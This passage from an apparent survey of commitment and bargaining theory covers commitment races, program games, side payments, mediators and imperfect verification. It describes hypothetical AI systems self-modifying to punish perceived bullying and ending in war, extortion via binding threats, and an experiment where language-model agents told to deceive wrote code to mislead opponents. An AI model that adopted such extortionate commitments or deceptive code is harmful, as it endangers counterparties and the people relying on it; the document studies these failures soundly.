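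Kokotajlo calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose solely by expected consequences and do not care how their situation came about. They threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a strong enough reason to protect their reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

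Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If Column can work out that Row is bound to demand 6, Column will settle for 4 even if the two have never communicated. Column can avoid this by committing before it thinks carefully about Row. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

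In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Many years later they meet, discover the difference and are locked into a war.

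The two standards can differ considerably. Suppose Row and Column are dividing 10 tonnes of fuel, and each tonne is worth 1 to whoever uses it. Row could use all 10 tonnes, but Column has room for only 5. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, so it gives each party 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party two thirds of what it could use, which is 6.67 for Row and 3.33 for Column. If Row insists on the second standard and Column on the first, they demand 11.67 tonnes between them. Each sees the other as a bully, even though both are asking only for what they consider fair.

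One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee such a disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do so. Another objection is that ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could make a lasting commitment simply by altering its code, might be harder to retaliate against than a person, and might have less reason to care about its reputation. These are reasons AI systems could be less able than people to avoid such fights, but they don't establish how often the fights would happen. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was big.

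An agent also has good reason to wait rather than race to commit if it expects that many opponents will not give way. In the prize game, demanding 6 is worse than waiting if the chance that the other party has also committed is above one in five.

### Whether better reasoning can stop the race

*Updateless decision theory* recommends following the policy that looks best from an agent's starting beliefs, whatever the agent learns later. Like functional decision theory, it can protect an agent from a lone threatener who reads the agent's policy. It also removes one reason to rush into commitments, since the agent can study an opponent without becoming easier to coerce.

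Two updateless agents can still clash. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it as early as possible. The policy they adopt is also only as good as the beliefs behind it. Suppose that Row and Column each start out 90% sure that the other will give way to a demand for 6. Each then expects an average of 5.4 from a policy of holding firm, compared with 4.9 from waiting, so both hold firm and get 0. Each can discover its mistake by reading the other's policy, but its own policy already requires it to hold firm.

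Another reply is that agents should never reward bullying. As in the payment game, this policy deters only a party that reads it before committing. If Column has already bound itself to demanding 6, Row gets 0 by refusing but would have gotten 4 by accepting. The policy also requires the parties to agree on what counts as bullying, and they may disagree, as in the fuel example.

A gentler version is to refuse just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. If Column demands 6, Row can accept the remaining 4 with probability 80%. Column then averages 4.8, so it would have done better to ask for 5. Row averages 3.2, less than it would get by always giving in but much more than it would get by always refusing. An honest disagreement about fairness then only sometimes leads to a fight. The rule is less helpful against very large demands. If Column demands 9, Row must refuse at least four times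 in nine to keep Column from gaining, and gets only 1 when it accepts.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that the parties don't need to hurry. It advises committing before looking at the other side, and a party can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided it doesn't look. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* similarly suggests that a party might close the channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments. The other party would then have less reason to lock in a high demand, since the demand would influence nobody.

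Both ideas reduce the pressure to commit early, but each party must still commit without knowing the other's commitment, as in the prize game. The essay on superintelligence predicts that very capable parties will guess each other's demands well, and it proposes a graded punishment for cases where they guess slightly wrong. Each party destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it had left for the other. It then destroys another half unit for every unit by which its own final share falls short of its demand.

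If both parties demand 5.1 out of 10, each ends up with 4.7 under this rule, so a small overlap causes a small loss. The extra half unit of punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, a party could demand 7 at no risk, since it would get 7 from a timid opponent and still keep 4.9 against a firm one. But larger overlaps cause large losses. If both parties demanded 6, each would get 2, and if both demanded 6.67 or more, they would get nothing.

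The flaw in the essay's main argument is that commitments made early and in ignorance can become advantageous again. The essay's conclusion was therefore later narrowed to the claim that this rule can prevent a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### Why readable programs can still clash

Program games don't solve the timing problem. Each program reads the other before it acts, but the people who write the programs still have to choose them without seeing each other's choice. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with its Scheduling Game. Two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants pick the same slot.

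| | Column picks Slot 1 | Column picks Slot 2 | Column picks Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row prefers Slot 1 and Column prefers Slot 2. Column could submit a flexible program that picks Slot 1 if Row's program is "always Slot 1" and Slot 2 otherwise. This seems clever because Column gives up Slot 2 only when Row's program would never pick it, and gets Slot 2 whenever Row is willing to yield.

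However, if Row expects Column to submit this program, Row's best reply is "always Slot 1", which gives Row a payoff of 3. Column can reason the same way about Row and submit "always Slot 2". Each program can read the other, but neither contains an instruction to accept the other's slot. They do not meet, so both get 0, although both would have preferred even Slot 3.

Row does not need to be very confident to take this risk. It could secure a payoff of 1 by always picking Slot 2, which matches either of Column's programs. Always picking Slot 1 yields 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the stubborn one, so it is the better choice if Row thinks the chance of facing the flexible program is more than one in three.

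DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each program is the best choice given its author's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. The two stubborn programs are not a program equilibrium, because either person would gain by switching if they knew what the other had submitted. People who played the game many times might correct their beliefs, but they can't do so in a single encounter. Even accurate beliefs would not guarantee agreement. In the randomised equilibrium of the prize game, each party knows exactly how likely the other is to commit, and they still sometimes fight.

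### Why a promise to withdraw invites high demands

The parties could try to avoid a clash by adding an escape clause. Each of the two AIs could demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. If both commitments contained this clause, both AIs would withdraw their demands and could then share the resource equally.

The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an AI might leave the clause out because it thinks the other party will demand more if it sees that the AI will withdraw. In the prize game, suppose Row demands 6 but will withdraw if Column has committed too. Column gets 5 if it includes the same clause and 6 if it demands 6 unconditionally. It could even demand 9, since Row would withdraw and accept 1. Row's clause therefore puts it in the same position as a party that waits, and each party again wants to be the only one firmly committed.

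Row could write a stricter clause, under which it withdraws only if Column's commitment has the same clause and otherwise holds firm. If both parties use it, they get 5 each, and neither can gain by switching to an unconditional demand, because the other would hold firm and both would get 0. The stricter clause supports a good equilibrium, much as Tennenholtz's program does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it works only if both parties adopt it and each program can detect the clause in the other. If Column has already locked in an unconditional demand for 6, Row's strict clause leads to a fight and Row gets 0, whereas the softer clause would have given it 4.

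## Side payments and the rules for making commitments

One party can't prevent a clash just by wording its own commitment well, but rules that apply to everybody might do better. One such rule lets the parties promise each other money, so that they can compensate anyone who would lose by accepting an efficient outcome. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, expect parties to reach efficient outcomes in this way if bargaining is free and contracts are binding.

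### How offers of payment can destroy a good equilibrium

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, examined this expectation in a two-stage model. The players first simultaneously announce binding offers of what they will pay each other after each combination of actions. They then choose their actions, knowing all the offers.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, offers of payment can sustain mutual cooperation. Each player promises to pay the other 1 if it alone defects. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2, the same as cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Neither player can gain from a more selfish offer. If Row offered Column slightly more than 1 to cooperate and then defected, Row would get slightly less than 2.

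The result changes if a lone defector gets 4 instead of 3. Row can then pay Column slightly more than 1 to cooperate while Row defects, which leaves Row with almost 3. Column can do the same to Row, but they can't both get almost 3, because no outcome is worth more than 4 in total. Mutual cooperation is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie found that every equilibrium is inefficient and has the players randomising over their offers.

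In that example, offers merely fail to help. In the following one, also from Jackson and Wilkie, they do damage.

| | Column picks Left | Column picks Centre | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without offers, Top and Left form an efficient equilibrium that gives each player 2. But suppose Row promises to pay Column 10 if Row picks anything except Middle, and 0.1 if they end up at Middle and Centre. Row will now certainly pick Middle, and Column's best reply is Centre, which earns it the 0.1. Row gets 2.9 and never pays the 10.

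Column can't protect itself by making an offer. Whatever Column promises, Row can promise the same amounts back, which cancels Column's offer, and add the selfish offer. A player's *solo payoff*, as Jackson and Wilkie call it, is the most that player could get if it were the only player able to make offers. In a two-player game, an equilibrium survives the introduction of offers only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. Here each solo payoff is 3, so the equilibrium that pays each player 2 does not survive. If both players make the selfish offer, Row ends up playing Middle and Column ends up playing Right, and both get 0.

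Offers can also remove inefficient equilibria. Two players might get 2 each if both choose one action, 1 each if both choose another, and nothing if their choices differ. Either player can then use an offer to steer both to the better action, so only the efficient equilibrium remains.

### Damage without threats of harm

Players in this model can only promise to give money away. They cannot threaten violence or take money by force. The damage arises because each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favour.

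A player who promises to make a payment if they take a certain action has less reason to take it, so the promise can make aggressive behaviour credible. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken. If Row swerves and Column drives straight, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. If Row drives straight and Column swerves, Row gets 2 and Column gets 0. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 10 if they crash. Row promises to pay Column 20 if Row swerves while Column drives straight. Driving straight is now Row's dominant action, so Column swerves. Compared with the outcome where Row swerves and Column drives straight, Row gains 1 without paying anything, and the players' total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

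Even so, such promises are less dangerous than conditional threats. In the payment game, if A and B act at the same time, A can use a large promise to bind itself to harming B. But B would suffer the harm whether or not it paid, so it would have no reason to pay. A's solo payoff is 0, and the outcome in which A leaves B alone survives.

### Why a third player makes promises stick

Jackson and Wilkie proved that with three or more players, every base-game equilibrium in which nobody randomises can still be reached when players can promise side payments. Players can also reach any outcome that gives everyone at least as much as such an equilibrium does. For example, a player can promise to pay each of the others a large sum if it departs from the agreed action. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this promise by offering the same sum back. With three players, a player who wants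 to cancel it has to offer twice what they would receive, which is too expensive.

The third player needs no actions or interest in the game, so two parties can get the same benefit by placing deposits with a neutral outsider. This protects bad equilibria as well as good ones. It also depends on the outsider's neutrality, because the outsider and one party acting together can cancel the other party's promise just as a single opponent could.

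Another remedy is to let players refuse payments. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) showed that a simple right of refusal is not enough to support efficient play in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the stronger temptation. Two players can support efficient play, however, if each commits in advance to accept money only when the other has made exactly the agreed offer. If one player makes a more selfish offer, the other rejects it and play returns to an equilibrium of the base game. Like the programs that compare texts, this acceptance rule is a commitment that depends on the other side's commitment.

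### Small promises and a right to stop

Geffner and colleagues changed the rules for making offers instead. Their procedure has several rounds:

1. Each player publicly adds to its binding promises. The total that it adds for any one outcome can't exceed a small cap. It can promise money to another player or promise to destroy it.
2. The players vote on whether to hold another round, which requires everyone's consent.
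3. Once anyone votes to stop, the players choose their actions, and all the promises made so far apply.

Consider one of their examples, in which two players can each keep an old system or adopt a new one.

| | Column keeps the old system | Column adopts the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps the old system** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Row adopts the new system** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Keeping the old system is Column's dominant action, so both players keep it and get 0, although the new system would be worth 7 to them in total. With a single round of unlimited offers, Row could bind itself to the new system and promise Column 1.1 for joining it. Column would join because holding out would give it −2, but it would end up with −1.9, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody could make offers.

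Now suppose the cap is 1. In each of six rounds, Row promises Column another 1 if both adopt the new system. They then stop and adopt it, which gives Row 4 and Column 3. If either makes a different promise or stops early, they both keep the old system and get 0. Row might like to stop after three rounds, when the new system would give it 7 and Column 0, but they would then keep the old system.

The cap makes this fallback reliable. If one player keeps the old system, the other loses 2 by abandoning it, and the promises made in one round are worth at most 1, which is too little to offset that loss. A selfish player would need several rounds to destroy the fallback, and the other player can stop the process after the first round.

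Geffner and colleagues proved that this method works for any finite game that has a suitable fallback equilibrium. If the cap is small enough, players can then support any division of the largest possible total that gives each of them more than the fallback. Even if they can only promise to destroy money, they can support any outcome that is better for everyone than the fallback.

The fallback must be *non-degenerate*, which roughly means that small changes in the payoffs can't destroy it. In one game, an equilibrium without this property gives each player 5 but depends on a tie between two of the first player's actions. The first player can break the tie by promising a tiny payment, which shifts play to an outcome that gives the first player about 9 and the other about 2. The theorem also assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs. Its proof does not give a practical figure for the cap,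 and a smaller cap requires more rounds.

These rules make efficient outcomes possible but don't guarantee them. The players can still stop immediately and keep the old system, or disagree about how to divide the gain. But because any player can end the process after one small round, the rules limit how much worse new equilibria can be than the original ones. Someone also has to run the process, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a mediator who collects the promises, ends the commitment stage when a player asks, and enforces the payments.

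They compared these rules with a simpler system in which any player can cancel all the promises after seeing them. The simpler system would support nearly the same outcomes, but they considered it unrealistic because it lets players void other people's binding contracts.

### Committing in a fixed order

*Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) studies a mediator who does not know the payoffs and can't move money. In the base game, players take turns and see each other's moves. Before it begins, the mediator goes through every decision that might arise and asks the player who would make it whether they want to commit to an action there. Commitments are voluntary and public, and the mediator enforces them.

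In a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Row moves first, Column can commit to cooperating if Row cooperates. As with Schelling's bond, both then cooperate.

The order in which the mediator asks the players for commitments affects the outcome. In another of their examples, Row picks Left or Right and Column responds. After Left, Column chooses between payoffs of (1, 4) and (3, 3), with Row's payoff listed first. After Right, it chooses between (0, 0) and (2, 2). If the mediator asks Row first, Row commits to Right, because Column would otherwise commit to the responses that leave Row with 1 after Left and 0 after Right. Both players get 2, although they could have had 3 each.

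Arieli and colleagues proved that a two-player game always reaches an efficient outcome if the mediator asks about each decision only after asking about all the decisions that could follow it, and finishes one branch of the game before starting the next. The result holds as long as the players are not indifferent between different outcomes.

This order guarantees an efficient outcome, but it also allows extortion. In the last example, Column goes first and commits to the 0, 0 response after Right and the 1, 4 response after Left. Row therefore picks Left and gets 1, but would have got 2 if nobody could commit. The same thing happens in the payment game if B decides whether to pay before A decides whether to harm B. The mediator asks A first, A commits to harming B unless B pays, and B pays 3.

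The guarantee does not extend to larger groups. Arieli and colleagues constructed a four-player game in which every order leads to an inefficient outcome for some payoffs, and they left the three-player case open. Even with two players, the mediator must be able to stop either player from making a binding commitment before their turn.

### Giving up options gradually

*Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) does not fix the order in which players commit. In every round, each player can permanently give up some of their actions at a small cost, give up the ability to make any more commitments, or do nothing. Once neither player wants to commit further, they choose from their remaining actions.

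This flexibility allows them to make concessions in turn, as in the following game.

| | Column picks A | Column picks B | Column picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row picks A** | 3, 3 | 0, 7 | −3, 2 |
| **Row picks B** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Row picks C** | 7, −3 | −1, −2 | −4, −4 |

Without commitments, both players pick B and get 1. If Row first gives up C and Column then gives up B, both will pick A and get 3, less the small cost of committing. If Column gave up B first, Row would commit to C, and Column's best reply would be A, leaving Row with 7 and Column with −3. One round of commitments is therefore not enough, and even with several rounds the players may still get only 1 each.

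Dutta and Ishii proved that, in this model, players who rank all the outcomes in the same way always reach the best one if they do not randomise while committing. The same is true of the *stag hunt*, in which cooperation is best for both players but risky for anyone who cooperates alone. The players may not need to commit at all, because each knows that the other could have committed to the cooperative action if it doubted they would reach the good outcome. Bad equilibria can return if the players have no option to give up further commitments.

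In other games, gradual commitments leave one or both players worse off. Dutta and Ishii give an example whose only equilibrium pays 8 each. When commitments are possible, both players may begin by giving up the actions that lead to that equilibrium, and they end up with slightly less than 6 each. A player who alone kept its action would get only 4, because the other would expect it to use that action and would choose the best response. In another example, the only equilibrium gives Row 2 and Column 4, but Row gives up an action to push Column into a different choice. The new outcome is also efficient, but it gives Row almost 4 and Column only 3.

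These rules do not require a mediator to set the order, but whenever a player gives up an option, that choice must be made visible and irreversible. This includes giving up the power to commit, which may be harder to enforce than giving up a particular action.

Some experimental evidence supports gradual commitment. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos studied a game in which groups often fail to coordinate because everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. People earned significantly more when they could talk and commit to their words in small steps than when they could only talk.

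### Agreements that need everyone's consent

So far, each player has been able to bind itself without the others' approval. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, proposed a negotiation in which commitments take effect only if everybody endorses them. In each round, the players take turns announcing how they will act, then vote on the whole set of announcements. If anyone rejects the set, the players start another round. If every round ends in a rejection, they play the base game without commitments.

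Xiong proved that this always leads to an efficient outcome if there are enough rounds, for any number of players who take turns in the base game and are not indifferent between outcomes. The argument has three steps:

1. An extra round can't hurt anyone, because any player can reject the first set of announcements and get what they would have got with one round fewer.
2. If the result with one round fewer is inefficient, some set of announcements would be better for everybody. The players would endorse it, so the extra round leaves them all better off.
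3. The game has a limited number of outcomes, so these improvements must eventually stop. They can stop only at an efficient outcome.

The veto also blocks extortion. In the payment game, A can't bind itself to harming B without B's approval, so B vetoes the threat and keeps its money. For the same reason, the veto removes every punishing equilibrium in the harm game that leaves somebody worse off than if nobody could commit.

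But the veto protects B only if A can't commit outside the negotiation. If A has already submitted a program that harms anyone who does not pay, B will face the threat whenever the talks fail. An authority must also be able to punish broken agreements. In Xiong's model, it punishes everybody with a penalty worse than any outcome of the game. To cover games in which players act without seeing each other's moves, Xiong considered a version that also imposes this penalty if the players never agree. In the last round, everyone then prefers any proposal to no agreement, so the veto no longer guarantees them what they would have got without commitments.

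*Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) assumes a weaker authority, which enforces a contract only if everyone agrees to it. If they don't all agree, each party does what is best for itself. For instance, firms forming a cartel cannot bind themselves to cut their prices to zero if another firm stays out. Courts would have to enforce only unanimous agreements, and nobody would have to carry out a costly punishment.

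Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma remains an equilibrium under this rule, because both players would defect anyway if the contract failed. The rule eliminates the harm equilibria, because a player who refused to sign would face an opponent with no reason to harm anyone.

The drawback of unanimity is that it protects whoever already has an advantage. In the shared-lane example, the neighbour who does no work would veto any contract that made him do his share, because the other neighbour cannot bind himself to let the lane decay.

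When the parties have private information, making an offer can change what happens if the talks fail. Celik and Peters illustrate this with two firms that choose how much to produce. Firm 1's unit cost is either 48 or 56, and firm 2's is either 52 or 80. The price is 80 minus their total output. Suppose each firm's two possible costs are equally likely, and firm 1's is in fact 48. If neither firm knows the other's cost, firm 1 expects a profit of 196 without an agreement.

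If firm 2's contract offer reveals its cost, firm 1's expected profit without an agreement falls to about 192. A low-cost firm 2 then produces 9.33 units instead of 8, because it knows that firm 1 will expect strong competition and produce less. Firm 1 therefore has less to gain by refusing a contract, even though nobody has threatened it. As a result, the firms can reach some agreements that would be impossible if their offers revealed nothing.

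## What happens when verification is partial, late or selective

Most of the results so far assume that each party can check the other's commitment before acting and that the check is always right. In practice, a check can fail, give a wrong result, come too late or cover only part of what matters. These faults can weaken both promises and threats, but not always equally.

### How often a check has to succeed

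Suppose an attempt to check the other side's commitment succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise reveals nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could submit a lenient program, which cooperates unless it detects that the other player's program is different. Two lenient programs always cooperate and get 2 each. If Column instead submits a program that always defects, Row's program detects this with probability *p* and defects, so Column gets 0. Otherwise Row cooperates and Column gets 3. Column averages 3(1 − *p*), so it has no reason to switch if *p* is at least 1/3.

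A strict program defects unless it confirms that the other program matches, much as DUPOC, unlike CUPOD, defects by default. Two strict programs are in equilibrium however small *p* is, because they never cooperate with a defector. But they cooperate with each other only when their checks succeed, so they average 2*p* each. When *p* is 1/3, they average 0.67, compared with 2 for lenient programs.

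In the payment game, A demands 3 from B and loses 1 if it has to carry out its threat to harm B. Suppose B verifies the threat with probability *p* and then pays, but otherwise disbelieves it and refuses, so that A has to carry it out. A's average payoff from threatening is 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* exceeds 1/4.

With these payoffs, a check that succeeds 30% of the time is reliable enough to support extortion but not lenient cooperation. The payoffs alone determine which of the two needs a more reliable check, as the next table shows.

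| Game | Payoff that varies | Value | Verification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | What a lone defector gets | 2.5 | 1/5 |
| | | 3 | 1/3 |
| | | 4 | 1/2 |
| Payment game | What harming B costs A | 0.5 | 1/7 |
| | | 1 | 1/4 |
| | | 2 | 2/5 |

Some of the bad equilibria from earlier need much better checks. In the lopsided deal, Column gets 0.2 by complying and 1.2 by defecting unnoticed, so a lenient program has to catch a defection at least five times in six. In the harm game, the equilibrium that costs each player 4.8 needs checks that succeed at least 80% of the time, because a player who refrains unnoticed loses only 4. Lenient programs therefore have more trouble holding someone to a very bad deal than to a fair one. Strict programs can support the lopsided deal at any *p*, although both players then gain less from it.

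Better verification can help the victim of a threat. When *p* is just above the threshold of 1/4, B loses 3 a quarter of the time and 5 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 4.5. With perfect verification, B always pays and loses only 3. B would be best off if *p* were below 1/4, since A would then make no threats.

B has reason to disbelieve threats it cannot check, because if it paid on A's word alone, A could collect without binding itself. But once *p* exceeds 1/4, B can work out that A would gain by binding itself even if B ignored every unverified threat. An unverified threat is then likely to be real, and B does better to pay if the chance that it is real is at least 60%. A could therefore collect the full 3 even if most of B's checks fail.

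### When the evidence can be wrong

A check can also give a false result. Bagwell showed that slight noise of this kind can destroy the advantage of moving first. In the following game, Row moves first and Column gets a reading of the move.

| | Column picks Left | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Up** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row picks Down** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

If Column always reads Row's move correctly, Row picks Up and Column picks Left, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 2. Now suppose the reading is wrong 1% of the time. If Column is sure that Row will pick Up, it treats a reading of "Down" as a mistake and picks Left anyway. Row would then gain by picking Down. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is Down and Right, where Row gets 2 and Column gets 1.

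The reply by van Damme and Hurkens also applies here. If Row picks Up 99% of the time, a reading of "Down" is equally likely to be true or false, so Column is willing to randomise after seeing it. If Column picks Left 49% of the time after that reading, Row has no reason to change either. Their average payoffs are about 2.99 for Row and 1.98 for Column, almost as much as with perfect observation.

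In *Perfect versus Imperfect Observability*, Huck and Müller (2000) tested three versions of a similar game in the laboratory, varying the quality of the signal. They found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

Column could also solve the problem by committing to act as if its reading were correct. Row would then average 2.98 by picking Up and 2.02 by picking Down. A program can make this commitment because its author fixes its response to each reading in advance, but the commitment can influence Row's choice only if Row knows those responses.

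Programs of this type can tolerate high error rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each lenient program's check is wrong with probability *e*, whether or not the other program matches. Two lenient programs sometimes defect because of false alarms, so each averages 2(1 − *e*). A program that always defects averages 3*e* against a lenient one. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as the checks are wrong no more than 40% of the time. With an error rate of 10%, a player who switches from the lenient program to constant defection lowers their average payoff from 1.8 to 0.3.

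### Seeing only part of a program

A check may be accurate but too narrow. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. This belief can range from complete ignorance to certainty.

They proved that some information of this kind is useless. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player wants. If both players can do this, and neither randomises, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the base game, because each player can switch to its best action without changing what the opponent sees or does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect.

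For example, Column might know only how Row's program behaves on a fixed set of tests. If the real game differs recognisably from the tests, Row can submit a program that passes all of them and then defects. Column may then know a great deal about the program without knowing anything that limits what it will do in the game.

To study intermediate cases, Duclaux and colleagues used the same eight programs as in their simulations of full readability. With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups:

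- In the first group, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. DUPOC appears in all of these equilibria, with a probability of at least one ninth.
- The second group is a single equilibrium in which both players randomise over the same three programs. They both cooperate 11 times in 18 and average 1.5 each.
- In the third group, both players always defect and get 0.

The three programs in the second group form a cycle. The first always cooperates. The second exploits the first but cooperates with its own copies. The last exploits the second and cooperates with the first, but defects against its own copies. The players use the first program half the time, the second a sixth of the time, and the last a third of the time.

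Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, measuring it as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. They also varied each program's *caution*, the minimum probability it must assign to suitable opponents before it cooperates. A suitable opponent is one the program would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

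Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 if the information concerned the programs' behaviour, and at 0.07 if it concerned the structure of their code. Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these thresholds, and none did below them. At a caution of 0.8, with information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every population cooperated at 0.48. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full transparency.

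The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. The thresholds are based on the assumption that DUPOC cannot find the proofs it needs in those pairings. If it can find them, populations can still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but this does not begin at a single threshold.

These experiments cannot test whether partial transparency also helps extortionists, because they use only the Prisoner's Dilemma and programs that cannot offer a lopsided deal.

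### Programs that language models write and read

Checking real code by formal proof is often impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. Verification then depends on a model's interpretation of the code, which is sometimes wrong.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* measured that rate for models available in 2025. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when all the labels in the code were scrambled. Programs that randomised were harder to classify. An error rate of 12% to 16% is well within the 40% that lenient programs can tolerate. However, none of the test programs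 were written to mislead the models, as an opponent's program might be.

In the same study, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten versions in turn and could read its opponent's previous version before writing the next. The programs could also read each other while playing. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped.

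Only the agents told to deceive often wrote code designed mainly to mislead the other side, but they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. Programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first version and much less afterwards, as agents adapted to what they had already seen. In simulated competition on the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over a population and remain stable. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff won.

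The experiment shows that language models can write workable conditional programs, but it doesn't separate the effect of readable code from that of repetition. Each encounter lasted ten rounds, so programs could also cooperate through ordinary tit for tat.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* uses short documents in ordinary language as strategies, instead of programs. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides which the dictator does. Every strategy plays both roles against every other.

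In a tournament of nine strategies, the one that shares with any strategy that would share with it scored highest. The unconditional cooperator and the unconditional exploiter scored lowest. Language models can recognise a cooperative strategy however it is phrased, so strategies don't need identical text to cooperate, but the models can also misread one. With the payoffs used, a strategy gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so being mistaken for an exploiter is much worse than sharing with one by mistake.

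Two of the strategies also punish players for how they treat others. One takes from anybody who is generous to exploiters, and therefore from the unconditional cooperator. The other takes from anybody who would take from an unconditional cooperator, so the two take from each other. Each can read the other's rule, but the rules still differ on who deserves punishment.

### When the news arrives late

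Accurate evidence can still come too late to be useful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each firm advances until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Until both have stopped, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

Stopping is an unconditional commitment because a firm cannot restart. In this case, each firm prefers to stop if its rival does too. If both firms are rational, each knows the other is rational, and each sees immediately when the other stops, then both stop at once in every equilibrium.

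If news of a stop takes time to arrive, a firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a disaster would come after one unit of time on average if the firms kept racing. If news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

Delay has a stranger effect if each firm fears that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, a probability of about 8%. Two rational firms might both stop immediately, or one might stop first and rely on the other to follow when it learns of this. The next table gives a firm's expected payoff from each choice, calculated with Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. "Speed of news" is the average number of reports that would arrive per unit of time.

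| Speed of news | If a rational rival stops now: stop too | If a rational rival stops now: wait for proof | If a rational rival waits for proof: stop first | If a rational rival waits for proof: keep racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news of a stop travels slowly, stopping together is an equilibrium, because a firm that waits for proof runs a risk for too long. Faster news reduces that risk, and above a speed of about 0.43 each firm would rather keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at a speed of about 1.79, when a rational rival would learn of the stop and follow soon enough. Between these two speeds, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

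Even with instant news, two rational firms at this level of trust could still race until disaster up to about 30% of the time under Fudenberg and Koh's bound. If the firms trusted each other more, they could coordinate with slower news.

The firms in this model can only stop or continue. Neither can commit to stopping if the other does, a commitment that would remove the temptation to let the other stop first. Fudenberg and Koh quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on how hard it is to get an enforceable agreement of this sort.

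### Revealing information only on conditions

Some private facts are dangerous to reveal even when revealing them would help reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, illustrate this with two countries close to war over a territory. Country 1 offers a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight for the whole territory.

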